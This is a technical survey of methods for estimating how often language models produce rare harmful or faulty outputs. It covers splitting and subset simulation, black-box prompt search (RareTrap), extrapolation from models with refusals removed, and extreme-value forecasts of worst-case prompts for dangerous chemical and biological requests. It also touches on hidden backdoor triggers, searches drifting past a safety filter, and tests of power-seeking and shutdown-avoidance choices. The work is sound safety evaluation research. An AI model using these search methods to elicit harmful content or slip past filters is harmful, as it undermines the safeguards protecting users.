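In one test, Qwen3-8B had to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. At α* = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers failed. If the slope were 1.5, the estimate for the fine-tuned model would be about 3 failures in 100,000. A 10 percent error in the slope would change that estimate by a factor of about 2.3, because the line extends over 5.5 units of α.

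Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE's estimates of 41 failure rates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. They also used the same failures for importance sampling. On 29 rates for short pieces of code, importance sampling tuned by the cross-entropy method had a typical error of a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for ALE, but it needed about four times as many judged answers.

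The results were less consistent for longer functions, which can fail in several ways. The table shows five of the 12 rates tested. Coverage is the share of directly counted failures whose exact program also appeared among the failures at α*. The last two columns give each estimate divided by the direct count, so 1 is perfect agreement.

| Direct count, failures per 100,000 | Coverage | ALE extrapolation | Importance sampling on the same answers |
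|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 8 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 110 | 61% | 1.26 | 4.56 |
| 390 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 19 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

With no coverage, importance sampling gave an estimate 77 times too low, much as the lopsided proposal gives too low an estimate when B is missing. Extrapolation was more accurate there because it needs the slope of the failure rate, not an example of every kind of failure. With high coverage, importance sampling was usually better. A tester can't calculate coverage without the direct count that these methods are meant to replace. A large gap between the two estimates is a warning, but agreement would not prove them right. In the second row, both are much too low.

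All the failures in the second row's direct count were false alarms. The programs loaded data safely but did not handle an error on a malicious file, so they failed the benchmark's security test without having the weakness it was meant to detect.

ALE works only if fine-tuning changed how often the failure occurs, since otherwise reversing the change won't make the failure more common. The evidence so far comes from one 8-billion-parameter model and short coding tasks.

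Like steering and iterative unalignment, ALE was tested on fixed prompts. If very few prompts can lead to a failure, as in the trigger model, a tester estimating the overall failure rate would need a proposal distribution for prompts as well as one for answers. The weight of each failure would then be the product of the two ratios.

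## Reaching rare failures through intermediate levels

Splitting starts from ordinary samples and works towards failure in stages. At each stage, the program keeps the samples with the highest severity scores and generates new ones from them. Unlike importance sampling, splitting doesn't need a proposal distribution that already produces failures.

### One small probability as six larger ones

Let F₁ be the event that an answer's severity score reaches a low threshold, F₂ the event that it reaches a higher one, and so on up to F₆, the failure itself. Every answer in F₂ is also in F₁, and likewise for each later pair, so

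P(F₆) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(F₆ | F₅).

If each factor is one tenth, the failure probability is one in a million. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) explains the advantage: each conditional probability is fairly large, so a much smaller sample is enough to estimate it. Subset simulation, the version that engineers use to estimate how often structures fail, works as follows with 1,000 samples per level:

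1. Draw 1,000 prompts from the prompt distribution D and score the target model's answers.
2. Set the first threshold at the score that the top 100 reach.
3. Make a small random change to each of those 100 prompts. An acceptance rule based on how probable the old and new prompts are under D decides whether to try the change. If the new answer scores below the threshold, go back to the old prompt and count it again.
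4. Repeat step 3 until each of the 100 prompts has produced nine more samples.
5. Set the next threshold at the score that the top 100 of these 1,000 samples reach, and continue until the threshold reaches the failure score.

The acceptance rule ensures that samples above the threshold appear in the same proportions as they would under D. A program that kept only the worst prompts would also find failures, but it could not estimate how probable they were.

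If the failure probability is one in a million, the sixth set of samples should contain about 100 failures. Reaching it takes 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 calls to the target, or 6,000 if the program also reruns the prompts it keeps. Direct sampling takes a million calls for one expected failure. The difference grows as failures get rarer. An example in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) used about 9,100 samples to reach a probability of one in a billion or less in nine steps of one tenth.

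Each step should be neither too large nor too small. If half the samples pass each level, reaching a one-in-a-million failure would take about 20 levels. If one in 1,000 passes, it would take only two, but about one sample in each set would survive. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for the fraction that passes.

The estimate is less precise than 5,500 calls would suggest. If all the samples were independent, the squared relative errors of the six factors would add up to about 6 × 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.054, for a relative error of 23 percent. But each new sample is a slightly changed copy of an earlier one, and every rejected change adds an exact duplicate. If four such samples carry as much information as one independent sample, the error doubles to 46 percent. Direct sampling would still need about 4.6 million calls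 to get the error that low.

Correlation can also make the procedure miss a whole kind of failure. Suppose only two of the first 100 survivors resemble the prompts that cause a particular failure. If neither has descendants in the next top 100, later levels will probably never return to prompts like them, and the remaining samples may not show that anything was lost. Comparing several full runs, each from new starting samples, is a better check than looking at the spread within one run.

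### Turning random numbers into prompts

Step 3 requires small changes and a distribution with known probabilities, and text provides neither. Parulekar and Liu avoid this problem by applying splitting to a model's internal activations, which requires white-box access. In September 2026, Eshra and colleagues described RareTrap, which needs only black-box access to the target.

RareTrap represents each prompt by a list z of 200 numbers, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. It converts them into a prompt using the token embeddings of a surrogate, which can be a small open model. For each of 40 positions, it computes a point in the surrogate's embedding space,

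eᵢ = μ + C^(1/2) Q Rᵢ z,

and picks the token whose embedding is nearest. Here μ is the average token embedding and C describes how the embeddings vary around it. Q is a random matrix that carries the 200 numbers into the larger embedding space, and Rᵢ is a random rotation for position i. The program draws Q and the rotations once and then keeps them fixed, so a given z always produces the same prompt.

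A small change to z moves all 40 points slightly, and some of them may end up nearest to a different token. The program can therefore change z in small steps, even though the prompt can only change by whole tokens. It sends each prompt to the target, scores the answer and raises the threshold as described above, without using the target's gradients or token probabilities.

Eshra and colleagues' first score was the number of tokens in the answer, and they counted 20,000 or more as a failure. Their second score measured repetition. It was one minus the product of the shares of two-, three- and four-token sequences that were distinct, and they counted 0.99 or more as a failure.

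### What RareTrap measured

The researchers tested ten open-weight models on both behaviours, and two frontier models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on length only. The table shows some results for answers of at least 20,000 tokens, all with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate.

| Target model | Estimated probability | Queries | Length thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 200 | 20,000 |
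| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% | 200 | 20,000 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | 1.3% | 1,900 | 3,706 → 20,000 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | 2,800 | 2,035 → 3,652 → 20,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 0.034% | 3,700 | 878 → 1,719 → 8,118 → 20,000 |

The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes from three steps of one tenth and a final set in which about 335 of 1,000 samples reached 20,000 tokens. Direct sampling with 3,700 queries would have produced about one such answer, far too few to measure the rate.

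RareTrap needed as few as 200 queries only when it did no splitting. It first tests 200 prompts, and if at least 20 fail, it reports the share that failed and stops. This happened in 16 of the 40 evaluations on open-weight models.

All of these failures were overly long or repetitive answers, which waste computation. Eshra and colleagues did not test harmful content. Length is an unusually convenient severity score because a program can measure it exactly and it varies even among ordinary answers.

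The probabilities also don't measure how often a model would fail in deployment. The prompts are strings of tokens that lie near random points, and they look little like what people type. Changing the surrogate changes the prompts, and doing so cut the estimate for Nemotron-Nano-9B from 54.5 to 0.93 percent. With longer prompts, the estimate for Qwen3-14B with the Qwen3-0.6B surrogate fell from 1.0 percent at 20 positions to 0.39 percent at 40 and 0.086 percent at 80. Eshra and colleagues recommend comparing models only under the same settings.

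A safety filter also affected the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6, blocking 73 percent of the initial prompts. By the fourth level it was blocking about 30 percent, because the program had moved towards prompts that passed the filter. On GPT-5.4, nearly all the answers that hit the limit had no visible text because the model had used every token on hidden reasoning.

Eshra and colleagues checked RareTrap against direct sampling in four cases. In each case, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95 percent confidence interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities this check covered, so the results do not show how well RareTrap would estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million failure.

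Estimates from single runs can be inaccurate. With the Qwen3-0.6B surrogate, the estimated probability for Nemotron-Nano-9B was 0.93 percent for answers of at least 20,000 tokens and 1.5 percent for answers of at least 100,000. Under the same prompt distribution, the second probability can't be higher, since every answer of at least 100,000 tokens is also at least 20,000 tokens long. The discrepancy probably comes from sampling error or a newly drawn mapping.

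### Moving effort between partial answers

Splitting can also work on a single prompt, by dividing the answer into stages as the model writes it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method. It starts many answers and pauses them at regular checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it groups the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in failure, then copies answers in small groups and drops some from large ones.

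Suppose 100 partial answers each have a weight of 0.01, and that two look promising while 98 do not. The program resamples 50 from each group. The 50 promising copies share their group's total weight of 0.02, so each has a weight of 0.0004, and the other 50 each have a weight of 0.0196. The model then samples each copy's remaining tokens at random, so copies of the same partial answer can end differently. If five of the promising copies end in failure and no others do, the estimated probability of failure is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

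All tokens come from the target model at its normal probabilities, so there is no proposal distribution to train. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average no matter how the program forms the groups, but the grouping determines how far a single estimate is likely to be from the truth.

The test used TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. For one story opening, about one continuation in 80,000 was toxic according to a classifier. Each run used 14,336 samples. Efficiency in the table is the number of samples that direct sampling would need for the same precision, divided by the number that Weighted Ensemble used.

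| How the program grouped partial answers | Runs that estimated zero | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| By the model's activations, then by toxicity score | 3% | 2.16 |
| By toxicity score throughout | 6% | 0.38 |
| At random | 91% | 0.18 |

Direct sampling with this budget would find nothing in about 84 percent of runs. The best version of Weighted Ensemble nearly always found a failure, but its estimates varied between runs by about 1.6 times the true probability. Grouping by toxicity score alone was less efficient than direct sampling, because the opening of a story often shows no sign of what comes later. The model's activations were a better early signal, but reading them requires white-box access.

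The reference probability has a relative error of about 28 percent because it comes from about 13 toxic stories among 1,048,576 direct samples. Liu and colleagues report that their best versions differ from it by 1 to 4 percent, but this doesn't show that those versions are accurate to within 1 to 4 percent.

In the three categories of harmful request that Liu and colleagues highlight, Weighted Ensemble's estimates of Llama-3.1-8B's failure rate were closer to the direct sampling estimates than those from the steering method of Angell and colleagues. For a request about illegal goods, the estimate was 0.25 percent from direct sampling, 0.31 percent from Weighted Ensemble and 0.57 percent from steering. Failures at these rates are not very rare, and the Weighted Ensemble and steering figures are each an average of only five runs.

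Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when testers change the definition of a failure after sampling. For another story opening, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3 and reused their samples. Direct sampling gave a new probability of 2.9 in 10,000, and three of the four Weighted Ensemble versions gave estimates within about 2 percent of that. Two methods with proposals tuned to the old threshold gave estimates about 60 percent too low, because those proposals rarely produced the milder toxic answers that now counted as failures.

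### Learning the severity score

If no suitable severity score exists, the tester can try to learn one from labelled examples, as *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does. It converts each sample into an embedding, then uses a formula called a "ruler" to score how close that embedding is to those of known failures. Subset simulation then raises the threshold on this score.

The first experiment estimated how often small changes to images of handwritten digits made a classifier misread them. Direct sampling gave an average of 0.40 percent, and ordinary subset simulation gave 0.96 percent. Subset simulation with the best measures of closeness to failure gave 0.40 percent, the same as direct sampling.

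For language models, the researchers collected answers from Llama-3.1-8B to repeated attacks by another model. They took embeddings from the internal activations of the judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B. High ruler scores did not coincide exactly with the judge's verdicts, so they corrected the estimate:

P(harmful) = P(high score) × precision/recall.

Precision is the share of high-scoring answers that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that score high. If 2 in 10,000 answers score high, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.75, then the corrected probability of a harmful answer is 1.6 in 10,000.

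The best ruler's estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6 percent on average, but the reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28 percent. The failures were also rare only because Wang and colleagues multiplied the attacks' success rates by an assumed share of attackers among users, such as one in 1,000. The success rates were 5 to 25 percent, which direct sampling could have measured easily.

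The correction requires labelled failures of the kind the tester wants to measure, and a tester who has never seen a failure cannot calculate recall. When the researchers switched to GCG-style attacks and kept the old correction, the error was about 42 percent. Refitting the correction on the new attacks reduced the error to 2.9 percent.

SCARCE also has a mathematical guarantee, but it is of limited use for safety. If the estimates at each level are not too high on average, the running estimate has at least a 95 percent chance of never exceeding 20 times the true value. The guarantee does not limit how far the estimate can fall below the true value, and underestimating is the more dangerous error before a release.

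### Regrowing part of an answer

Dorman and colleagues also fix the prompt, but they revise complete answers. Their method, transition path sampling, comes from physics, where researchers use it to study rare changes in molecules. The program cuts the current answer at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and measures a chosen property φ of the result. It accepts the new answer with probability

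min(1, exp(b(φ′ − φ))),

where φ′ is the new value and b sets how strongly the program favours high values. It always accepts an increase. If b is 0.5 and the value falls by 2, it accepts the new answer 37 percent of the time and otherwise keeps the old one. Accepting some decreases helps the program leave an answer that cannot be improved by a single cut.

After enough steps, the program visits each answer y in proportion to p(y) · exp(bφ(y)), where p(y) is the model's probability of giving that answer. The researchers increase b in ten stages, starting each stage from the previous stage's last answer. They combine the samples from all the stages, using importance weights to recover the original probabilities.

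Dorman and colleagues used TinyStories-8M, a smaller version of the model Liu and colleagues used, and asked how often its continuations of a story about a rhinoceros would be very hard to read. They measured difficulty with a standard readability index that rises with word and sentence length, on which 14 corresponds to university level. Direct sampling generated about 4.2 million continuations. Transition path sampling generated about 8 million for a similar number of tokens, because it rewrites only about half of each continuation on average.

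Direct sampling produced few or no examples at the extremes, while transition path sampling covered the whole range. Dorman and colleagues say that 8 million generations were enough to study continuations with properties that occur in an estimated one in 100 trillion samples, though that rate is too low to check by direct sampling. When they doubled the number of steps, some of the smallest estimates changed by nearly their full value, so they consider those estimates probably correct only to the order of magnitude.

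Many of the texts rated hardest to read were one syllable repeated dozens of times, which the index treats as an extremely long word, rather than sophisticated prose. The model gave such text a fairly high probability because, once the repetition had started, each further repeat was likely. The search had found both an unusual failure of the model and a weakness in the index. Dorman and colleagues suggest quickly filtering out such answers by counting repeated tokens, since the index can only be computed on the complete text.

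The basic method needs no access to weights or token probabilities, but the tester must be able to make the model continue from a partial answer. Long answers may need a better way of proposing changes than cutting the answer at a random point and having the model continue from there.

### When failure comes as a sudden jump

All these methods need a signal that rises before the failure occurs. Suppose a model behaves badly only when the prompt begins with a secret sequence of four tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. If the severity score rose with each correct token in order, a tester could find the tokens one at a time, in at most 4 × 50,257 = 201,028 tests. If the score changed only when all four were correct, there would be about 6 × 10¹⁸ combinations to search, and failed tests would not help the tester choose which to try next.

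Subset simulation cannot make progress in the second case. If every harmless answer has the same score, there is no top tenth, and the 100 prompts the program keeps are no closer to the trigger than the other 900. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, 5,500 calls have at most about a 0.5 percent chance of finding it, as with direct sampling, and duplicates reduce that chance further.

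The thresholds sometimes show that a level has made no progress. In one RareTrap run on Qwen3-14B, the second level's length threshold was 275 tokens, the same as the first's. Later levels reached the limit, but Eshra and colleagues report no probability for that run. They warn that tied scores can bias the estimate and that their program does not correct for this.

A search can still work when the score jumps sharply between levels. RareTrap's thresholds often went from about 1,000 tokens straight to 20,000, because answers that failed to stop tended to continue to the limit. The search still worked because prompts with moderately long answers were more likely than others to lead to answers that reached the limit.

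A search can also raise the score steadily while moving away from the failure. If a judge gives higher scores to rude answers, the search will collect prompts that provoke rudeness, and these may be nothing like the trigger that makes the model write insecure code. The thresholds would still rise as they do in a successful search.

Dorman and colleagues recommend using expert knowledge or a trained reward model to build a smoothly varying substitute score when the property of interest is almost always zero. For a secret trigger, building such a score would require knowing something about the trigger or finding a trace of it in the model's activations.

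## Forecasting failures that no test has shown

When a test finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but that limit doesn't depend on how close the model came to failing. If the worst prompt in a small test had a one-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst prompt in a test ten times larger had a one-in-1,000 chance, an even larger test would probably include prompts with a higher chance still. In their 2025 paper, Jones and colleagues turned this idea into a method for forecasting risk at a scale nobody has tested.

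### Extending the line of the worst prompts

Let Q(n) be the threshold such that one prompt in n has a higher elicitation probability. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest elicitation probability is a rough estimate of Q(1,000), and the tenth-highest is a rough estimate of Q(100). The test is too small to estimate Q(100,000) directly, so the tester has to extrapolate.

The method first converts each elicitation probability p into an elicitation score,

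ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and can take any value, so a straight line drawn through the scores never leads to a probability above 1.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, that maximum approximately follows one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that it follows the one called Gumbel. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then for high scores

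log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where a is negative. They chose Gumbel partly by analogy with training, in which the logarithm of a model's loss falls along a straight line as the logarithm of computation rises. Picking the worst of n prompts is also a kind of optimisation, so they expected a similar line. This is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't prove that the line is straight.

With m test prompts, the forecast works as follows:

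1. Measure the elicitation probability of every prompt and convert it to a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores.
3. Assign the i-th highest score a survival probability of i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these survival probabilities.
5. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

(The 2025 paper doesn't give the formula in step 3. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, inferred it from one of the paper's graphs.)

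The last step needs the score that one prompt in n exceeds. At that score S equals 1/n, and log(1/n) is −log n, so

−log n = aψ + b, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

Converting back gives Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ)). The formula printed in the paper has a sign error, with log n − b instead of log n + b.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.0001 and the worst in 1,000 has 0.001. Their scores are −2.220 and −1.933, so the score rises by 0.288 each time n grows tenfold, which gives *a* ≈ −8.0 and *b* ≈ −22.4. For 10,000 prompts, the forecast score is −1.645, which corresponds to a probability of 0.0056. The sign error would give 0.98 instead. For 100,000 prompts, the forecast probability is about 0.02.

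The same calculation works with base-10 logarithms. The logarithm of the probability goes from −4 to −3, three-quarters of its former value, and each further tenfold increase in n multiplies the logarithm by three-quarters.

Small changes in the test results can change the forecast a lot. If the worst prompt in 1,000 had a probability of 0.002, a line through the same two points would give a forecast of about 0.06 for 100,000 prompts. If the probability were 0.0005, the forecast would be about 0.006. Fitting ten points makes the forecast less dependent on any one of them, but the line still extends far beyond the data.

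### Three risks from one line

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. They forecast the worst-query risk (the highest elicitation probability among n prompts) as Q(n).

The tester estimates the behaviour frequency (the share of prompts whose probability of failure is above a chosen threshold) by finding the n at which Q(n) equals the threshold and taking 1/n. In the example, Q(n) reaches 10 percent when n is about 6.6 million, so about one prompt in 6.6 million would fail at least 10 percent of the time.

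The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model gives one answer to each of n prompts:

1 − (1 − p(x₁)) · (1 − p(x₂)) · … · (1 − p(xₙ)).

The program estimates this by simulation. It draws n elicitation probabilities at random, taking the common ones from the test results and the rare, high ones from the line.

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous. The table continues the example. Its last column covers only the worst 1 percent of prompts, so the full aggregate risk would be at least as high.

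| Prompts after release | Forecast worst-query risk | Aggregate risk from the worst 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 2% | 42% |
| 1 million | 5% | 99.6% |

A developer worried about a single leak of dangerous information would look at the aggregate risk. The worst-query risk matters more if users can find the worst prompt and send it repeatedly.

### How accurate the forecasts were

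The main experiment used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from at most 1,000 prompts and compared them with results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. For aggregate risk, they reused prompts and compared the forecasts with results on up to 500,000.

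They compared the method with a log-normal fit, which assumes that the scores of all prompts follow a normal distribution. The fit's forecasts therefore depend mostly on typical prompts. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, with the equivalent factor in brackets.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 (50) | 2.4 (240) |
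| Behaviour frequency, from 1,000 prompts | 0.76 (6) | 4.04 (11,000) |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 (20) | 2.5 (330) |

The line did better on all three, but its average error was still a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72 percent of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28 percent must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 prompts cut the line's average error by 0.68 powers of ten, compared with 0.08 for the log-normal fit.

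Before a release, underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34 percent of cases, and the log-normal fit did so in 72 percent. The worst of n prompts exceeds Q(n) about 63 percent of the time, so even a forecast that got Q(n) exactly right would underestimate more often than the half that Jones and colleagues expect of an unbiased method. The line is therefore more biased towards overestimates than it appears from the 34 percent figure.

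Schwarzer and Niekum trace part of this bias to step 3, which assumes that about one prompt in m would exceed the highest of m scores. On a log scale, the average is closer to one in 1.8m. The same kind of estimate for the tenth-highest score is off by only about 5 percent, and this difference makes the fitted scores rise too steeply as n grows. A different formula in step 3 would remove this part of the bias, but not the random variation between test sets.

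Jones and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, while varying the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Their method's forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice had an average error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. But the two methods did about equally well when the researchers averaged over groups of ten questions. The questions were also invented and had only two options, and a model may behave differently when it has tools and a real task.

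In another test, the researchers used the forecasts to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attack prompts. They chose the better option 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent if they had always chosen the one that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, they chose correctly 79 percent of the time.

### What the forecasts counted as harm

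Measuring small elicitation probabilities by sampling would take a very large number of answers to every test prompt. In most experiments, Jones and colleagues instead chose one harmful sentence per substance and calculated the probability that the model would answer with exactly that sentence. This takes one run of the model per prompt and works even for very small probabilities.

But a model can give the same information in many ways, and the probability of one sentence leaves out all the others. Angell and colleagues criticise the method for relying on such hand-written substitutes. A prompt that makes the chosen sentence likely may not be the one most likely to get a useful answer in different wording, so the forecast could be accurate for that sentence but wrong about how often the model gives the harmful information.

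A second measure was the probability of a key word within the sentence, given the words before it. These probabilities are higher, but they apply to the case where an attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer.

The third measure was the closest to actual misuse. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. They forecast the worst-query risk for up to 10,000 prompts with an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5. The error was 0.47, or a factor of 3, if they instead assumed that the highest probability in the test would stay the highest. They correctly predicted 75 percent of the cases in which no test prompt had reached 50 percent but a later one did.

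The errors are much smaller than in the main experiment, partly because the measured probabilities span a narrower range. With 100 answers per prompt, the lowest measurable probability above zero is 1 percent, while the sentence probabilities could be many orders of magnitude lower. Classifying answers by whether they contain a key word can also cause mistakes, since a refusal might mention the word.

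### When the highest scores leave the line

The forecast assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Even when they do, it can fail if the riskiest kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 nearly always gets a harmful answer. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99 percent chance of containing no such prompt, and its results could still lead to the forecast that the worst of 100,000 prompts will get a harmful answer 2 percent of the time. But a set of 100,000 prompts has a 63 percent chance of including at least one that nearly always gets a harmful answer.

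Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat's moderation data. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's answer would begin with an offensive word. For all 11 models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest off, the true value was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. This ratio did not consistently rise or fall with model size.

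This was a hard test, because each forecast used only 44 prompts, fewer than half as many as in the smallest test by Jones and colleagues. The first word of an answer is also a narrow measure of harm. With 5,000 test prompts and different measures, including answer length and a toxicity classifier's score, forecasts were instead too high on average for four of five measures. Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that some of these measures have a ceiling, so the highest scores level off while the line keeps rising, but their further checks did not confirm this.

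Real use can also break the assumption that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt. A person who rewrites a prompt after each refusal may soon reach prompts that random draws from the original distribution would almost never produce. Users also find new applications as models improve. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled when the model was tested on only the mildest type of attack and then deployed against the other types.

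Past traffic or a small trial release can supply more realistic test prompts. Jones and colleagues also suggest repeating the forecast after release, using the highest elicitation probabilities seen so far. Repeating it would pick up gradual changes in how people use the model but might not provide advance warning of sudden ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. If the scores of common prompts carry little information about those of rare ones, no forecasting method can make up for it. They train the model so that a forecast from a small set of prompts matches the highest scores in a larger one. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold on new passwords. In their first attempts on toxic WildChat prompts, training ruined the models, and most replies consisted of asterisks.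 With gentler training, the models still answered normally, and the squared error fell about threefold. Training a model against a risk score can also make that score a worse guide to actual harm, so they recommend checking the result with measures not used in training.

### Forecasting without a fitted line

Angell and colleagues replaced the hand-written sentences with direct estimates of how likely each prompt is to get a harmful answer, which they had obtained by importance sampling. They also did without the Gumbel assumption. If F(τ) is the share of tested prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

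1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If 3 of 2,300 tested prompts exceed a threshold of 10 percent, F(τ) is about 0.9987, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts exceeds the threshold is 73 percent.

The researchers pooled all 7,725 prompts from their rewording experiment, took a random 30 percent as the test set and treated the rest as new prompts. The forecasts matched the results closely at several thresholds. But the random split made forecasting easier, because each request had 25 rewordings and nearly every new prompt had at least one other version of the same request in the test set. Holding out whole requests would better show how well the method works on untested topics.

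The formula also cannot forecast anything worse than the test has shown. If none of the 2,300 prompts exceeds the threshold, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new prompts. By the rule of three, up to one prompt in about 770 could still exceed it, and at that rate the chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts does so would again be 73 percent. Jones and colleagues use the fitted line to forecast beyond the highest tested probability, which requires assuming that the line continues.

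### Extrapolating from a less safe model

A tester can also extrapolate from one model to another while keeping the prompt fixed. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri use a less safe version of the target model, on which the failure is common. They mix the two models' logits for each possible next token:

mixed logit = t · (target's logit) + (1 − t) · (unsafe model's logit).

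The parameter t runs from 0, the unsafe model, to 1, the target. The program samples answers at values of t where failures are common enough to count, then extrapolates to t = 1. Like the activation extrapolation described earlier, this method can give an estimate even if the target never fails in the test.

The search starts at t = 0.95 and moves towards the unsafe model in steps of 0.05, sampling ten answers at each step, until at least half comply with the harmful request. The program then works back towards the target, sampling up to 100 answers per step, and stops when none complies. Finally, it fits a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate.

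For example, if 30 percent of answers comply at t = 0.5 and 3 percent at t = 0.6, the rate falls tenfold with each step of 0.1. If that trend continues for four more steps, to the target at t = 1.0, the estimated rate there is three in a million. At that rate, direct sampling would take about 330,000 answers on average to produce one failure.

Pernice and Aranguri tested this on Qwen3-4B and a version with its refusal direction removed. From 200 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark, they selected the ones that Qwen3-4B never complied with in 100 answers. They then measured how well each method separated the requests that got at least one compliant answer in 100,000 from those that got none. Their method did this as well as direct sampling that used up to 30 times as many answers.

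This result concerns only the ranking, which would be equally good if every estimated probability were 1,000 times too high. It doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. The labels may also contain errors, because a single mistake by the judge in 100,000 answers was enough to put a request in the wrong group. The reported saving is in the number of answers. The saving in computation is probably closer to 15-fold, because each mixed answer requires running both models.

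The method also beat importance sampling, but the comparison used the unsafe model as the proposal distribution without tuning it. Angell and colleagues had tuned their proposal distribution to resemble the target more closely, which should make the estimates more precise.

The extrapolation is based on an observation rather than a theory. Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls in roughly a straight line once the rate is below 50 percent, and they warn that this may not hold elsewhere. If the rate in the example stopped falling at t = 0.8, measurements at t = 0.5 and 0.6 would not show it, and the target would comply three times in 10,000, 100 times the forecast.

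ALE, the method of Reichherzer and colleagues described earlier, also assumes a straight line but needs only one batch of judged answers. If the true relationship has curvature c, extrapolating over a distance d causes an error of about ½cd² in the logarithm of the rate. The distance in their example with Qwen3-8B is 5.5 units, so a curvature of only 0.1 would change the estimate by a factor of about 4.5.

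Pernice and Aranguri see their method as complementary to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, because their method deals with chance in the answers to a given prompt and the forecasts deal with differences between prompts. A tester could use mixed models to estimate the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 prompts and then extend the line through the ten highest. Any error in the first extrapolation would carry over into the second. Like ALE, mixing works only if the second model fails more often than the target, and removing refusals might not make failures more common if they depend on a hidden trigger or are of an unfamiliar kind.

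## What finds and failed searches show

Every method so far depends on a judge to decide which answers are harmful. When failures are very rare, even a fairly accurate judge flags many more safe answers than harmful ones. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the model may be safe or the search may have missed its failures.

### When most flags are false alarms

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000, and a judge flags 90 percent of harmful answers and 1 percent of safe ones. In a million answers, the judge flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged answers, or about 1 in 112, are harmful.

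In general, if P is the failure rate, s the share of harmful answers that the judge flags (its recall) and f the share of safe answers that it flags, then the share of flags that are correct (its precision) is

Ps/(Ps + (1 − P)f).

| Failure rate | Harmful answers flagged per million | Safe answers flagged per million | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
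| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.9 | 10,000 | 0.009% |

The same judge looks excellent on a test set where half the answers are harmful, but on its own it is nearly useless for finding a failure that occurs once in a million answers. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, at least half its flags would be correct only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one in 11,000 safe answers.

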